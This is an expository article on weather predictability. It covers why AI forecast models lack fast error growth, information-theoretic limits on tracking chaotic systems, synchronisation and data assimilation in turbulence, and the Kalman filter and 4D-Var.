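GraphCast also lacks the feature that sets the limit in physics-based models, where very small errors grow much faster than large ones. Selz and Craig (2026) tested several AI models in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* and found that none reproduced this behaviour in a physically consistent way. Some showed no faster growth and no sign of a fundamental limit. Others showed faster growth, but only because of rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

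In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to coarse-grained training data, which omit small motions, rapid changes or some of the variables. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 km, and AI models usually learn from it in steps of 6 to 24 hours, so a single thunderstorm hardly appears in the data.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this explanation on the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations whose true behaviour they could compute. It has 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small motions and change about ten times as quickly. They trained networks of identical design on versions of the data with different amounts of detail. Networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors. In networks trained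 only on the slow variables, at a time step ten times as long, small errors in those variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system.

An AI model can therefore lack fast error growth even when the system it learned from has it, so GraphCast's lack of such growth is poor evidence that the atmosphere lacks it too.

The coarse networks nevertheless made better forecasts. After the equivalent of four and a half days, their errors in the slow variables were about a seventh as large as those of the networks with complete data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that a coarse network learns the average effect of the fast variables but avoids their rapid error growth. More detailed training data can therefore worsen forecasts of the large patterns, at least with networks that learn one step at a time.

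Pangu-Weather allowed a similar comparison with real weather because it has separate networks for time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With 24-hour steps, forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days and tiny differences grew slowly. With one-hour steps, forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days and tiny differences grew quickly, first at small scales and then at larger ones.

This evidence is weaker than the Lorenz 96 experiment. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect in the hourly network, which generates more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains and can become unphysical near the poles. In physics-based models, the fastest early error growth coincides with rain, but in this network it did not always do so. A two-day forecast also takes 48 hourly steps, each adding error, while a nine-day forecast takes only nine daily steps. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability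 of Global AI Weather Models*, found with a much simpler network that one big step to the target time gave better forecasts than many small ones. Accumulated error may therefore explain much of the lost skill.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to reconstruct past weather from later conditions. The reconstructions were useful for 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for forecasts. In the real atmosphere, friction and mixing erase small-scale detail, so small errors grow very quickly when the equations are solved in reverse. Since the networks could reconstruct most of a week, they must have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

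Most AI models are trained to minimise the average error, which rewards blurred forecasts that lack small features. This alone does not explain the missing fast error growth, because all the Lorenz 96 networks were trained this way and still produced fast growth when the data were complete. Sharper, probabilistic models have not clearly solved the problem either. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 50-member ensembles from four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, for one starting date in June 2021. In all four, uncertainty moved from smaller to larger scales over time, as it should.

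Their results for small scales are harder to interpret. At widths of about 400 km, the forecasts from GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3 differed from the start by about as much as they ever could, so the spread had no room to grow. Only NeuralGCM, a hybrid with a physics-based core, started with less than a tenth of that spread, and its spread did not grow rapidly as expected. But its grid of 1.4 degrees barely resolves motions of that width, and part of its training left them out. Chen and colleagues also found that GenCast and AIFS-ENS accumulate energy at the smallest scales, where ECMWF's model loses it. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* reports the same upward drift in GenCast. These models evidently mishandle small motions, but only the NeuralGCM forecasts could really test whether errors grow fast, and they covered only one date.

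### What each reading implies for measurement

The atmosphere may have a real limit near two weeks, which AI models don't reproduce because they lack the small, fast motions that impose it. Alternatively, small motions may barely affect large ones, so AI models lose little by leaving them out. Vonich and Hakim favoured the second explanation in their study of 2020. Their forecasts had followed the real atmosphere, not another run of the same model, and they thought this was easiest to explain if the atmosphere is at least that predictable at large scales.

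A tenfold cut in today's measurement errors would extend forecasts by roughly three to five days, whether or not the two-week limit is real. A second tenfold cut would add perhaps a few hours if the limit is real, but under weak coupling it would add another 3.3 days at GraphCast's doubling rate. Each later cut would add the same 3.3 days, for as long as someone can pay for the precision.

Under either view, forecasters have little reason to measure every small eddy to predict next week's weather. The measurements would go out of date too soon if the two-week limit is real, or would matter little if small eddies only weakly affect large weather patterns. Such measurements could still help predict a local storm over the next few hours.

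The case for a real limit is currently stronger than the case against it. The month-long forecasts were the main new evidence against a limit, and the follow-up has weakened that evidence. But the case for a limit still rests almost entirely on theory and physics-based models. AI models without fast error growth cannot confirm it, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that an AI model is not necessarily wrong just because it disagrees with a physics-based one.

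### Tests that could separate them

A useful test would be to repeat the fitting in a simulated world where the limit is known. Researchers could run a storm-resolving physics model twice, with starting states that differ only by tiny noise, until the large weather patterns no longer resemble each other. They could then train GraphCast on that model's output and fit a starting state to each run. If GraphCast matched both runs for a month, from starting states that differed by less than today's analysis error, this would show that month-long fits are possible despite a two-week limit. The results for 2020 would then be weak evidence against the limit. If GraphCast diverged from both runs after about two weeks, its success with the real atmosphere would be much harder to dismiss.

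Another test would compare the adjusted states with readings from instruments that ERA5 did not use. The adjustments should bring the starting state closer to those readings if they correct real errors, but not if they mostly compensate for GraphCast's faults. Vonich and Hakim say that such independent observations and more forecast models are necessary to show that a starting state has become more accurate. Running the adjusted states in a physics-based model would also help, because Pangu-Weather and GraphCast may share faults.

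The most direct test of the two-week limit would be to fit a forecast's starting state only to observations made before the forecast begins, then compare the forecast with the weather that follows. If such forecasts of daily weather patterns regularly stayed useful for three or four weeks, the limit would be wrong. If they didn't, the limit could still be wrong, because today's observations may be too poor to identify the right starting state.

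## How many bits per day it takes to track a chaotic system

A weather centre needs new readings every day just to know the state of the atmosphere as well as it did the day before, because errors in its estimate grow if it relies on its model alone. Mathematicians have worked out the least new information this takes for systems that follow fixed rules. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

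The doubling map, the simplest example, takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops any whole-number part. In binary notation this moves every digit one place to the left and deletes the first, so 0.1011001 becomes 0.011001. An observer who knows ten binary digits of the starting number knows only nine digits of the next number, and after ten steps knows none. To keep knowing ten digits, the observer must receive one new digit, or one bit, per step. These digits were already in the starting number, but to the observer they look like coin tosses. In this sense a chaotic system produces new information, although its rules contain no randomness.

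### The data-rate theorem

The general result is the data-rate theorem from engineering, where a controller may have to track a drone or a submarine over a link of limited capacity. A sensor at one end measures the complete state. A coder turns the measurements into a stream of bits, and a decoder at the other end uses the bits to estimate the current state. The coder and decoder are both given the system's rules and the same starting estimate, which has an error of at most δ. The theorem gives the smallest capacity at which the decoder can keep tracking the state.

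Kawan, Hafstein and Giesl (2021) recount in *A subgradient algorithm for data-rate optimization in the remote state estimation problem* that, for linear systems, this capacity is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors larger than 1. If errors triple at every step in one direction, double in another and halve in a third, the decoder needs log₂ 3 + log₂ 2, or about 2.6 bits per step, with no bits needed for the shrinking direction.

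For nonlinear systems, the channel capacity needed depends on how tightly the estimation error must be limited. *Remote state estimation problem* (Kawan, Matveev and Pogromsky, 2020) defines a weak and a strong guarantee. The weak guarantee is that the error stays below any limit the user names, if the starting error is small enough. The strong guarantee is that the error never exceeds a fixed multiple of the starting error. *On the relation between topological entropy and restoration entropy* (Kawan, 2018) states that the weak guarantee requires a capacity above the system's topological entropy, and the strong one a capacity above its restoration entropy. Any capacity above the restoration entropy is also enough to make the error shrink exponentially towards zero.

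At a fixed resolution, the number of n-step histories an observer could tell apart grows roughly as 2^(hn). The topological entropy is the limit of h as the resolution gets finer.

Restoration entropy starts from a small ball of possible states with radius δ. After n steps the rules have stretched the ball, and covering the result takes several balls of the original size. The coder has to tell the decoder which of them contains the true state. Restoration entropy is the number of bits per step that this takes from the worst starting state, for very small balls and long times:

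h_res = lim (1/n) max over x of Σᵢ max(0, log₂ αᵢ(n, x))

Here αᵢ(n, x) are the factors by which n steps stretch or shrink small errors around the state x, one for each direction.

Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy describes the average case. If the possible states are divided into cells, a typical path passes through a sequence of them. The entropy is the average uncertainty, per step, about the next cell when all the earlier ones are known, for whichever division makes that uncertainty largest. *Kolmogorov-Sinai entropies identify optimal observables for prediction and dynamics reconstruction* (2026) describes it as the average rate at which the system produces information. Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is never larger than topological entropy, which is never larger than restoration entropy.

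Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is also the easiest of the three to estimate. David Ruelle proved that it cannot exceed the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, the long-run growth rates of small errors. Yakov Pesin proved that it equals that sum if the system's long-run statistics are smooth, and later work showed that smoothness along the growing directions is enough. Dividing the sum by ln 2 converts it to bits, so each growing direction adds one bit every time an error along it doubles. Lorenz's three equations have one positive exponent, 0.906, and produce about 1.3 bits per unit of model time, or nearly one bit per loop.

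### Why the strong guarantee costs more

In the doubling map, errors double everywhere, and all three entropies equal one bit per step. In the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), error growth depends on x. If we write x as sin²(πθ/2), with θ between 0 and 1, the map becomes the rule Lorenz used to idealise the peaks in his convection equations, and errors in θ double at every step. Replacing x by θ does not change how fast the number of distinguishable histories grows, so the logistic map's topological entropy is also one bit per step.

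Measured in x itself, a small error is multiplied by |4 − 8x| at each step. At x = 0 the factor is 4, and the map sends 0 back to 0, so errors there quadruple at every step. Keeping them from growing takes log₂ 4, or two, bits per step. The factor is no larger anywhere else between 0 and 1, so the restoration entropy is exactly two bits per step.

Suppose an observer receives only one bit per step and estimates the state as 0 when it is 10⁻⁶. For about ten steps, the map quadruples the error and the incoming bit halves it, so the error doubles each step. It reaches about 10⁻³ and then stops growing. If the error started at 10⁻¹², it would reach only 10⁻⁶. The observer can keep the error below any chosen limit by starting accurately enough, which meets the weak guarantee. But the final error grows as the square root of the starting error, so no fixed multiple of the starting error bounds it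 in every case, and the strong guarantee fails.

Lorenz's equations have a similar point at X = Y = Z = 0, where the fluid is at rest and small disturbances grow at a rate of 11.8 per unit of time, 13 times the long-run average. The strong guarantee therefore requires at least 17 bits per unit of time, although the system produces an average of 1.3 bits.

Topological entropy and restoration entropy usually differ. For a standard class of chaotic maps, Kawan proves that they can be equal only if errors grow at the same average rate along every path, and a slight change in the map's rules easily destroys that uniformity. Topological entropy can also jump when the rules change slightly, so a tracking scheme based on it may fail if the model is a little wrong. Kawan and colleagues show that an upper estimate of restoration entropy holds up much better under small model errors. Since every weather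 model is a little wrong, it is safer to plan for the higher rate, restoration entropy.

### Entropy figures for atmospheric models

Researchers have calculated Kolmogorov–Sinai entropies for several simplified models of the atmosphere. *Fluctuations, Response, and Resonances in a Simple Atmospheric Model* (Gritsun and Lucarini, 2017) uses a single layer of air over the northern hemisphere. *Covariant Lyapunov Vectors of a Quasi-geostrophic Baroclinic Model* (Schubert and Lucarini, 2015) uses two layers and varies the temperature contrast between equator and pole that drives the winds. *A New Mathematical Framework for Atmospheric Blocking Events* (2019) gives values for two versions of a three-layer model.

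| Model | Variables | Growing directions | Entropy per day | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (Gritsun and Lucarini) | 231 | 28 | about 2 | 2.9 |
| Two layers, 40 °C contrast (Schubert and Lucarini) | 504 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Two layers, 50 °C contrast | 504 | 55 | 3.15 | 4.5 |
| Two layers, 66 °C contrast | 504 | 88 | 12.51 | 18 |
| Three layers, northern hemisphere (*A New Mathematical Framework for Atmospheric Blocking Events*) | 513 | 37 | 2.13 | 3.1 |
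| Three layers, global | 1,449 | 154 | 11.2 | 16 |

These figures are averages, and the number of bits needed varies from day to day. In the smaller three-layer model, the number of directions in which errors were growing varied by nearly a factor of ten. It was higher than usual during blocking events, when a stationary pressure pattern obstructs the normal westerly winds. For blocks over the Atlantic, the number peaked as they formed and as they broke up.

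The largest model in *Exploring the Lyapunov instability properties of high-dimensional atmospheric and climate models* (De Cruz, Schubert and colleagues, 2017) was a global one with about 60,000 variables. Errors grew in only 61 directions with a weaker temperature contrast and in 68 with a stronger one. In a smaller model that coupled the atmosphere to an ocean, entropy kept rising with finer resolution unless the model included the friction that damps small motions, which made the entropy level off.

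### Why weather centres need so much more data

Eighteen bits would fit into three letters of text, while weather centres take in many millions of readings a day. Much of the difference arises because the theorem's sensor sees the whole state and its coder sends only what the decoder does not yet know. A thermometer reports the full temperature at one place, and the forecast already had most of that right. If the forecast and the thermometer have independent, bell-shaped errors of typical size F and s, a reading provides

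½ log₂(1 + F²/s²) bits

If the forecast and the thermometer have equal errors, a reading adds half a bit of information. If the forecast is three times as accurate as the thermometer, the reading adds only 0.08 bits, even if the report takes up 16 bits. Readings from neighbouring instruments also largely duplicate one another, and many readings measure patterns in which errors would have died out anyway.

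The models in the table also leave out most of the weather. The largest exponent in the three-layer model is 0.14 or 0.24 per day, depending on the version, whereas *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* gives 0.35 to 0.5 for the real atmosphere. None of these models simulates individual thunderstorms or the eddies inside them. If each of the smallest eddies, 2.4 mm wide, adds one direction in which errors grow by a factor of e every 0.4 seconds, tracking a cubic metre of air takes about 20 trillion bits a day. That estimate is crude and probably too high, but it shows that the number of bits needed to track the atmosphere depends almost entirely on the smallest motion the observer wants to follow. A few bits a day may be enough for the broadest wind patterns in a simple model, but no network could supply enough to track every eddy.

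The theorem also assumes that the decoder knows the system's rules exactly and that nothing disturbs the system from outside. *Numerical approximation of the data-rate limit for state estimation under communication constraints* (Hafstein and Kawan, 2018) cites a result by Andrey Savkin that, with real noise, making the errors arbitrarily small requires an infinite data rate. Keeping them within a fixed tolerance requires only a finite rate, but some of the bits then go into correcting for the noise and the model's faults.

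### Tracking is not forecasting

If an observer receives information exactly as fast as the system produces it, the observer's knowledge of the current state stays equally precise, and the forecast horizon stays constant. In the doubling map, an observer who knows ten binary digits of the current state and receives one more at each step can always forecast up to ten steps ahead.

Predicting further ahead requires knowing the starting state more precisely. To forecast a further time τ, the observer needs λτ/ln 2 more bits in each direction where errors grow at rate λ. Over all these directions, the extra bits add up to the entropy multiplied by τ. In the one-layer model, forecasting ten more days requires about 29 extra bits, which distinguish some 500 million times as many starting states because each bit doubles the number. The required precision grows exponentially with the extra time,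 although the number of bits grows only in proportion to it.

Extending a forecast takes surprisingly few extra bits. The data-rate theorem gives the same minimum rate for a small tracking error as for a large one, so once the observer has the extra bits, maintaining that precision takes no more bits per day than before. An observer of the doubling map who receives two bits per step gains a binary digit of precision at every step, and after 30 steps can forecast 30 steps further. This all assumes that the sensor can measure those digits.

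### Why each further bit is harder to measure

The twentieth binary digit of a temperature is as easy to transmit as the first, but harder to measure. If the temperature can lie within a range of 64 °C, the first digit identifies which half of the range it is in. Ten digits fix it to within 0.06 °C and twenty to within 0.00006 °C. By the square-root rule, averaging N independent readings adds only ½ log₂ N bits, so a million thermometers at one spot supply ten more bits than a single one.

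Patience doesn't help much either. Suppose the error in some quantity doubles between one reading and the next, and each reading has a typical error of s. By the time a new reading arrives, the previous one is good only to 2s, the one before it to 4s, and so on. Independent readings combine by adding the inverses of their squared errors, which gives

(1/s²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4/(3s²)

The error of the best estimate therefore settles at √(3/4) s, or 0.87s. Even years of past readings make the error only 13% smaller than it would be with the latest reading alone. If the quantity did not change, a hundred readings would cut the error to a tenth of a single reading's error.

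Just before each reading, the forecast error in this example is twice 0.87s, or 1.73s. By the formula for a thermometer's reading, the new measurement then provides exactly one bit, as much as the system has produced since the last reading. A thermometer ten times as accurate also provides one bit per reading, but it keeps the error at a tenth of the old level and so extends the forecast by 3.3 doubling times. This gain comes from reading finer digits, and the observer could not get it by waiting longer with the old thermometer.

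In turbulence, halving the width of the smallest eddies an observer tracks raises the required number of bits per day nearly thirteenfold, because there are eight times as many eddies to follow and each turns over about 1.6 times as fast.

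## Inferring what is not measured from what is

The data-rate theorem assumes a sensor that measures the whole state. A weather network measures only part of it, and satellites, for example, measure temperature far more easily than wind. But the variables of a chaotic system affect one another, so a record of one contains information about the others. Delay embedding recovers the missing variables from past readings alone. Synchronisation also requires knowledge of the system's rules. An observer feeds the readings into a model built on those rules, and the model's state gradually approaches that of the real system.

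### One variable and its past

Suppose an observer of Lorenz's convection equations records only X. If X′ is the rate at which X changes, the first equation rearranges to

Y = X + X′/10

and the second to

Z = 28 − (Y + Y′)/X

X and its first and second derivatives together determine the whole state, except when X is zero. Three closely spaced readings of X are enough to estimate X and both derivatives.

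Floris Takens proved in 1981 that the observer doesn't need the equations. His theorem, which *Takens' embedding theorem with a continuous observable* (2015) restates, covers states that lie on a smooth, bounded space of dimension d. For typical rules and a typical measured quantity, 2d + 1 successive readings correspond one-to-one with the state, so two different states never produce the same readings. That many readings are enough because an object of dimension d can generally fit in a space of more than 2d dimensions without crossing itself. For example, a curve scribbled on paper usually crosses itself, and each crossing point stands for two places on the curve, but in three dimensions a slight shift separates the strands.

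For Lorenz's three variables this means seven readings of X. In 1991 Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli showed that the number of readings need only exceed 2D, where D is the box-counting dimension of the attractor, the set of states to which the system keeps returning. Covering the attractor with boxes of width r takes about r^(−D) boxes. Lorenz's attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, so five readings are enough. *A probabilistic Takens theorem* (2018) lowers the threshold from 2D to D, so three readings are enough if we ignore exceptional states with a total probability of zero. Plotting each reading of X against the two before it produces a distorted copy of the attractor, with both of its lobes.

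The word "typical" matters because no number of Z readings can determine the full state. Lorenz's equations stay the same if X and Y both change sign, so every history of Z fits two states, one in each lobe.

Noise is a more common problem. Suppose the readings of X, which swings over a range of more than 30, have random errors of 0.01 and are 0.01 time units apart. Estimating how fast X′ changes means dividing small differences by the square of the spacing, so at a typical value of X the error in Z is about 3, roughly 300 times the error in X. Wider spacing helps up to a point, but over long gaps chaos weakens the connection between one reading and the next. As *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) points out, Takens's theorem allows states that are far apart to have nearly identical lists of readings. A little noise then makes those states indistinguishable.

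### Waiting for the weather to repeat itself

Delay embedding also allows forecasting without equations. The observer searches the record for an analogue, a past stretch that resembles the latest readings, and predicts whatever followed it. This works only if the record contains a close match. On an attractor of dimension D, finding a match twice as close takes a record about 2^D times as long and adds one error-doubling time to the forecast. Doubling the length of the record therefore adds only 1/D of an error-doubling time, which is nearly half in Lorenz's system.

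In 1969 Lorenz looked for analogues in the real atmosphere, using five years of twice-daily pressure maps of the Northern Hemisphere. He found many mediocre matches but no good ones. Huug van den Dool explained why in 1994, estimating that it would take about 10³⁰ years of data to find two maps of an area as large as the hemisphere that matched to within the observational error of the time. Lengthening the record hardly improves the forecast. The global model of De Cruz and colleagues had at least 61 directions in which errors grew, so its attractor has at least 61 dimensions. At that dimension, if errors double daily, a record twice as long would add less than half an hour to the forecast.

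Good analogues exist for small areas, or for two or three broad patterns taken alone, and van den Dool got better results by combining several past maps than by using the single best match. GraphCast learned to forecast from a few decades of weather, a further sign that data can replace equations without whole-globe analogues. This was probably possible because the way a patch of air responds to its surroundings recurs far more often than a state of the whole hemisphere.

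### Driving a copy of the system

Louis Pecora and Thomas Carroll introduced synchronisation in 1990. In their construction, an observer who knows Lorenz's rules runs a copy of the Y and Z equations from an arbitrary starting point, but inserts the true X at every moment. If e and f are the copy's errors in Y and Z, subtracting the true equations from the copied ones leaves

de/dt = −e − Xf

df/dt = Xe − (8/3)f

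Multiplying the first equation by e and the second by f and adding them cancels the terms containing X:

½ d(e² + f²)/dt = −e² − (8/3)f²

The right-hand side is negative unless both errors are zero, so the total error shrinks by a factor of at least e^t (e ≈ 2.7) in time t. After ten time units it is at most 1/22,000 of its original size. Left to run freely, the same system would have multiplied a small error by nearly 9,000 in that time.

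Pecora and Carroll's general condition is that all the conditional Lyapunov exponents must be negative. These exponents are the long-run growth rates of errors in the unobserved variables while the observed ones stay correct. The condition is harder to establish than it looks, and Balmforth, Tresser and colleagues (1997), in *Master-slave synchronization and the Lorenz equations*, complained that the literature on the Lorenz case mixed true claims with false ones. Ozan and Wynn (2026), in *A sliding mode observer perspective on chaos synchronisation of turbulent flows*, give the proof above for X and a computer-assisted one for Y. Inserting Z alone failed from most of the starting points they tried, because when Z is given, doubling a correct solution for X and Y produces another solution. The copy's X and Y can therefore stay at twice their true values forever.

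One variable in three is not enough for every system. In a nine-variable model of turbulent flow between two walls, Ozan and Wynn had to insert at least five variables to get reliable synchronisation. Small errors in the remaining variables could also grow considerably before they decayed, and this was worse in more strongly turbulent flow.

### From three variables to a fluid

No observer can measure a fluid's velocity at every point. In 1967 Ciprian Foias and Giovanni Prodi proved that in two-dimensional flow, a finite number of large-scale patterns, called determining modes, fix the long-run behaviour of everything else. If two flows under the same forces match in those patterns from now on, their smaller eddies converge too. This happens because viscosity damps small motions that the larger ones don't sustain.

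Instruments measure at scattered points, however, and forcing a model to match them exactly produces jagged fields. Azouani, Olson and Titi (2013), in *Continuous Data Assimilation Using General Interpolant Observables*, proposed a gentler method known as nudging:

dv/dt = F(v) + μ[I(u) − I(v)]

Here u is the real flow, v the model's estimate and F the known rules. I(u) is a coarse map made from readings a distance h apart, and I(v) is the same kind of map made from the model. Wherever the maps disagree, the last term pulls the model towards the readings at a rate μ. If μ is too small, chaos drives the estimate away from the real flow faster than the corrections can bring it back. If μ is too large for the spacing, the corrections create ripples between the stations faster than viscosity can smooth them out.

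Azouani and colleagues proved that in a periodic two-dimensional box, if the stations are close enough together, some value of μ makes the error vanish exponentially. The sufficient number of stations grows slightly faster than the Grashof number, which measures the strength of the outside forces driving the flow relative to the viscosity resisting it. Simulations converge with far fewer stations than the proof requires. *Abridged continuous data assimilation for the 2D Navier-Stokes equations* (2015) shows that the observer needs only one of the two velocity components, and *Projectional continuous data assimilation on the torus* (2026) proves convergence from coarse readings of the velocity along a single direction.

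### Winds from temperatures

In 1969, Jule Charney, Milton Halem and Robert Jastrow conjectured that a history of temperatures alone, on a fine enough grid, would be enough to infer the winds and pressures. Mathematicians have since proved this for a simplified model of planetary-scale flow and for convection in porous rock, where fluid moves so slowly that the temperature field directly determines its velocity.

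In turbulent convection, nudging a model toward measured temperatures fails to recover the velocities. *Reconstructing Rayleigh–Bénard flows from temperature-only measurements using the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (Fossella, Biferale and colleagues, 2026) explains how knowing the temperatures differs from knowing the velocities. When the velocities are known, errors in temperature drift with the flow and diffuse away, but when only the temperatures are known, errors in velocity can grow by drawing on velocity differences already in the flow, so they are not guaranteed to shrink.

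They then recovered the velocities anyway, with an ensemble Kalman filter, which runs many forecasts in parallel to estimate how errors in temperature and velocity are correlated. Each temperature reading could then correct the velocities immediately. The table shows the total velocity error in a simulated two-dimensional flow on a 64 × 64 grid, with eight sets of readings per Lyapunov time. An error of 40 means that the estimated flow does not resemble the true flow at any scale.

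| Grid points with a thermometer | Velocity error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 |
| 25% | 1.3 |
| 6.25% | 6.1 |
| 1.56% | 29.5 |

At 6.25% the filter still tracked eddies of every size, but at 1.56% it tracked only the largest. Clustering the thermometers worked poorly compared with spreading them out. When they filled the central quarter of a larger grid, the flow carried some accurately tracked eddies outwards, but chaos soon made the estimate diverge from the true flow. Far from the thermometers, the estimate was no better than a random state.

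So nudging had failed even though the temperatures contained enough information. The experiment's conditions favored the filter, though, because the flow was two-dimensional and the model obeyed exactly the same equations as the "real" flow. The filter needed 2,000 parallel forecasts even on the small grid and 10,000 on the larger one, and Fossella and colleagues consider the method far too computationally demanding for operational weather forecasting in this form.

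### How small the observed eddies must be

The evidence for three-dimensional turbulence comes from simulations. Yoshida, Yamaguchi and Kaneda found in 2005 that the smaller eddies converged to the true ones only if they kept inserting all the motions with wavenumbers below about 0.2/η, where η is the Kolmogorov length. Lalescu, Meneveau and Eyink put the threshold at 0.15/η in *Synchronization of Chaos in Fully-Developed Turbulence* (2012). Across their five sets of simulations of increasingly turbulent flow, the threshold stayed nearly fixed relative to the Kolmogorov length, so stronger turbulence requires finer observation. They concluded that velocity readings 10 to 15 Kolmogorov lengths apart would be enough to recover everything smaller.

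For the air considered earlier, with a Kolmogorov length of 2.4 mm, that spacing is 2.4 to 3.6 cm. Each cubic metre would need between about 20,000 and 70,000 sensors. That is at least a thousand times fewer than the roughly 70 million needed at Kolmogorov spacing, but still far too many to be practical for the atmosphere. The network also could not leave large gaps. In *Synchronization of turbulence in channel flow*, Wang and Zaki (2021) measured all but one layer of the flow and could recover the missing layer only up to a thickness of about twice the Taylor microscale, roughly the distance the smallest eddies travel in their lifetimes. In air with gusts of 1 m/s, this allows a gap on the order of a metre. The observer would also need a model that resolves eddies this small, which *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) rules out for any conceivable model of the atmosphere.

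Two-dimensional flow can be reconstructed from far less data. Inubushi and Caulfield (2025), in *Dimensional dependence of synchronisation in turbulence*, drove such a flow with a force that repeated four times across the box. Supplying the patterns with wavenumbers below 4 was enough to recover the rest of the flow, but stopping at 3 was not. By a simple count, the supplied patterns amount to 44 numbers, which determined several thousand others.

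They explain the difference by where errors grow. In three dimensions, the fastest-growing errors are near wavenumber 0.2/η, so an observer who sees only larger eddies leaves some of these errors uncorrected, and they spread back to the large scales. In two dimensions, errors seem to grow only in patterns at least as large as the forcing, and observing those patterns leaves nothing to amplify the smaller errors. They call the two-dimensional explanation tentative, and they tested only one kind of flow. The two-dimensional result is still relevant to weather, because above about 400 km the atmosphere's energy spectrum resembles that of two-dimensional turbulence. Coarse readings may therefore recover much of the broad circulation, but not the thunderstorms within it.

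Better algorithms have not removed the threshold. *State estimation in homogeneous isotropic turbulence using super-resolution* (2025) tested a variational method, which adjusts the starting state until the model fits the data, and the reconstructions grew worse as the data became coarser. *Turbulence generation and data assimilation in wall-bounded flows* (2026) uses a generative AI model to fill in small eddies from much sparser readings. These eddies are statistically plausible, but others would also fit the readings.

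### When the readings stop

Synchronisation keeps errors small only while data keep arriving. Once a forecast begins, the model runs without new data and its errors grow again. Azouani and colleagues calculated that if errors shrink at a rate α during the observing period and then grow at a rate β, predicting a time T ahead requires an observing period of about (β/α)T, plus a constant. In Lorenz's system, each additional time unit of inserting X would extend the forecast by at least 1.1 time units.

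Observing for longer helps in this calculation, which assumes perfect readings of X. An exact value of X has endless digits, so it supplies far more than the minimum bit rate. With noisy readings, the errors in Y and Z stop shrinking once they are comparable with the noise in X. Observing for longer then adds little, just as waiting with an old thermometer gained almost nothing in the previous section. The error in Fossella and colleagues' filter also levelled off. With frequent readings, the filter's temperatures became more accurate than the thermometers, but some error always remained.

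Inference can therefore replace many instruments, but a forecast from inferred winds lasts no longer than one from measured winds of the same accuracy. In the simulations of Lalescu and colleagues, recovering the smallest eddies to one part in a thousand took about 50 of the eddies' turnover times, or some 20 seconds in the air described above. Once the readings stopped, chaos would make the estimate of these eddies useless within seconds or tens of seconds.

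## How observations become a starting state, and where the methods fail

Nudging pulls a model towards the readings at a rate fixed in advance, however accurate they are. Weather centres instead weight each reading by comparing its likely error with the forecast's. This follows Bayes' rule, which data assimilation applies repeatedly.

Before a reading arrives, the latest forecast gives every possible state x a probability p(x). The instrument's error statistics give p(y|x), the chance of reading y if the true state is x. Multiplying the two gives the probability of each state once the reading is known:

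p(x|y) ∝ p(x) · p(y|x)

The model carries these probabilities forward to the time of the next reading, where they become the new p(x). If the model and the error statistics are correct, no other method gives a smaller average squared error from the same readings. But a computer would have to track a probability for every possible state of the atmosphere, which is infeasible. All working methods therefore rely on simplifying assumptions, and they fail when those assumptions are wrong.

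### The Kalman filter with one variable

Rudolf Kalman published the standard solution, now called the Kalman filter, in 1960. It is exact if all errors follow a bell curve and the model is linear, so it magnifies large and small errors by the same factor. The errors then continue to follow a bell curve, and the filter only has to track the curve's centre and variance.

Suppose a forecast temperature has an error variance of p and a thermometer has an error variance of r. The filter moves the estimate from the forecast towards the reading by a fraction K = p/(p + r). If the forecast's variance is three times the thermometer's, the estimate moves three quarters of the way. The result is the analysis, and its variance a follows from

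1/a = 1/p + 1/r

Until the next reading, a time Δt later, chaos multiplies the error by e^(λΔt) and the variance by e^(2λΔt). After enough cycles the growth between readings cancels the gain from each reading, and the analysis variance settles at

a = r(1 − e^(−2λΔt))

The table applies this to errors that double every day. The first row is the earlier example of one reading per doubling time.

| Readings per day | Analysis variance | Typical analysis error | Forecast time gained |
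|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75r | 0.87√r | – |
| 2 | 0.50r | 0.71√r | 7 hours |
| 4 | 0.29r | 0.54√r | 16 hours |

When readings are already frequent, doubling their number halves the variance and adds half a day to the forecast. Adding a full day then takes four times as many readings, as under the square-root rule. Halving the thermometer's typical error adds a full day regardless of how often it is read.

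Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues (2020) found in *Data assimilation for chaotic dynamics* that the frequency of observations mattered more than their accuracy in a 20-variable model of the atmosphere. They take this as encouragement for using crowdsourced readings. The one-variable formula does not predict this result. The likely reason is that errors left uncorrected for too long grow so large that the linear approximation fails.

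### 4D-Var and the ensemble Kalman filter

Global weather models have hundreds of millions of variables. The filter needs a covariance for each pair, which measures how closely their errors are related. Even 100 million variables would require 10¹⁶ covariances, far too many to update with every forecast.

One way round this is 4D-Var, short for four-dimensional variational assimilation. It searches for the starting state whose forecast best fits all the readings in a window of several hours, by minimising

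J(x₀) = ½(x₀ − b)ᵀB⁻¹(x₀ − b) + ½ Σₖ (yₖ − H(xₖ))ᵀR⁻¹(yₖ − H(xₖ))

Here b is the previous forecast of the starting state, and B is the covariance matrix of its errors. The yₖ are the readings at time k, and R is the covariance matrix of their errors. The model takes x₀ to the state xₖ, and H computes what the instruments would read in that state, such as the radiation reaching a satellite. The first term penalises differences between the starting state and the forecast, and the second penalises differences between the computed and actual readings.

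To find the minimum, the computer runs the model forward, then runs its adjoint, a companion program that traces each mismatch back to the starting values that caused it. It adjusts those values and repeats the cycle many times. Vonich and Hakim used much the same method with GraphCast, but fitted it to later weather instead of readings. 4D-Var assumes bell-shaped errors and a good estimate of B, and its basic version also assumes that the model has no errors within the window. If the window is too long, chaos gives J many separate low points, and the search can end in the wrong one.

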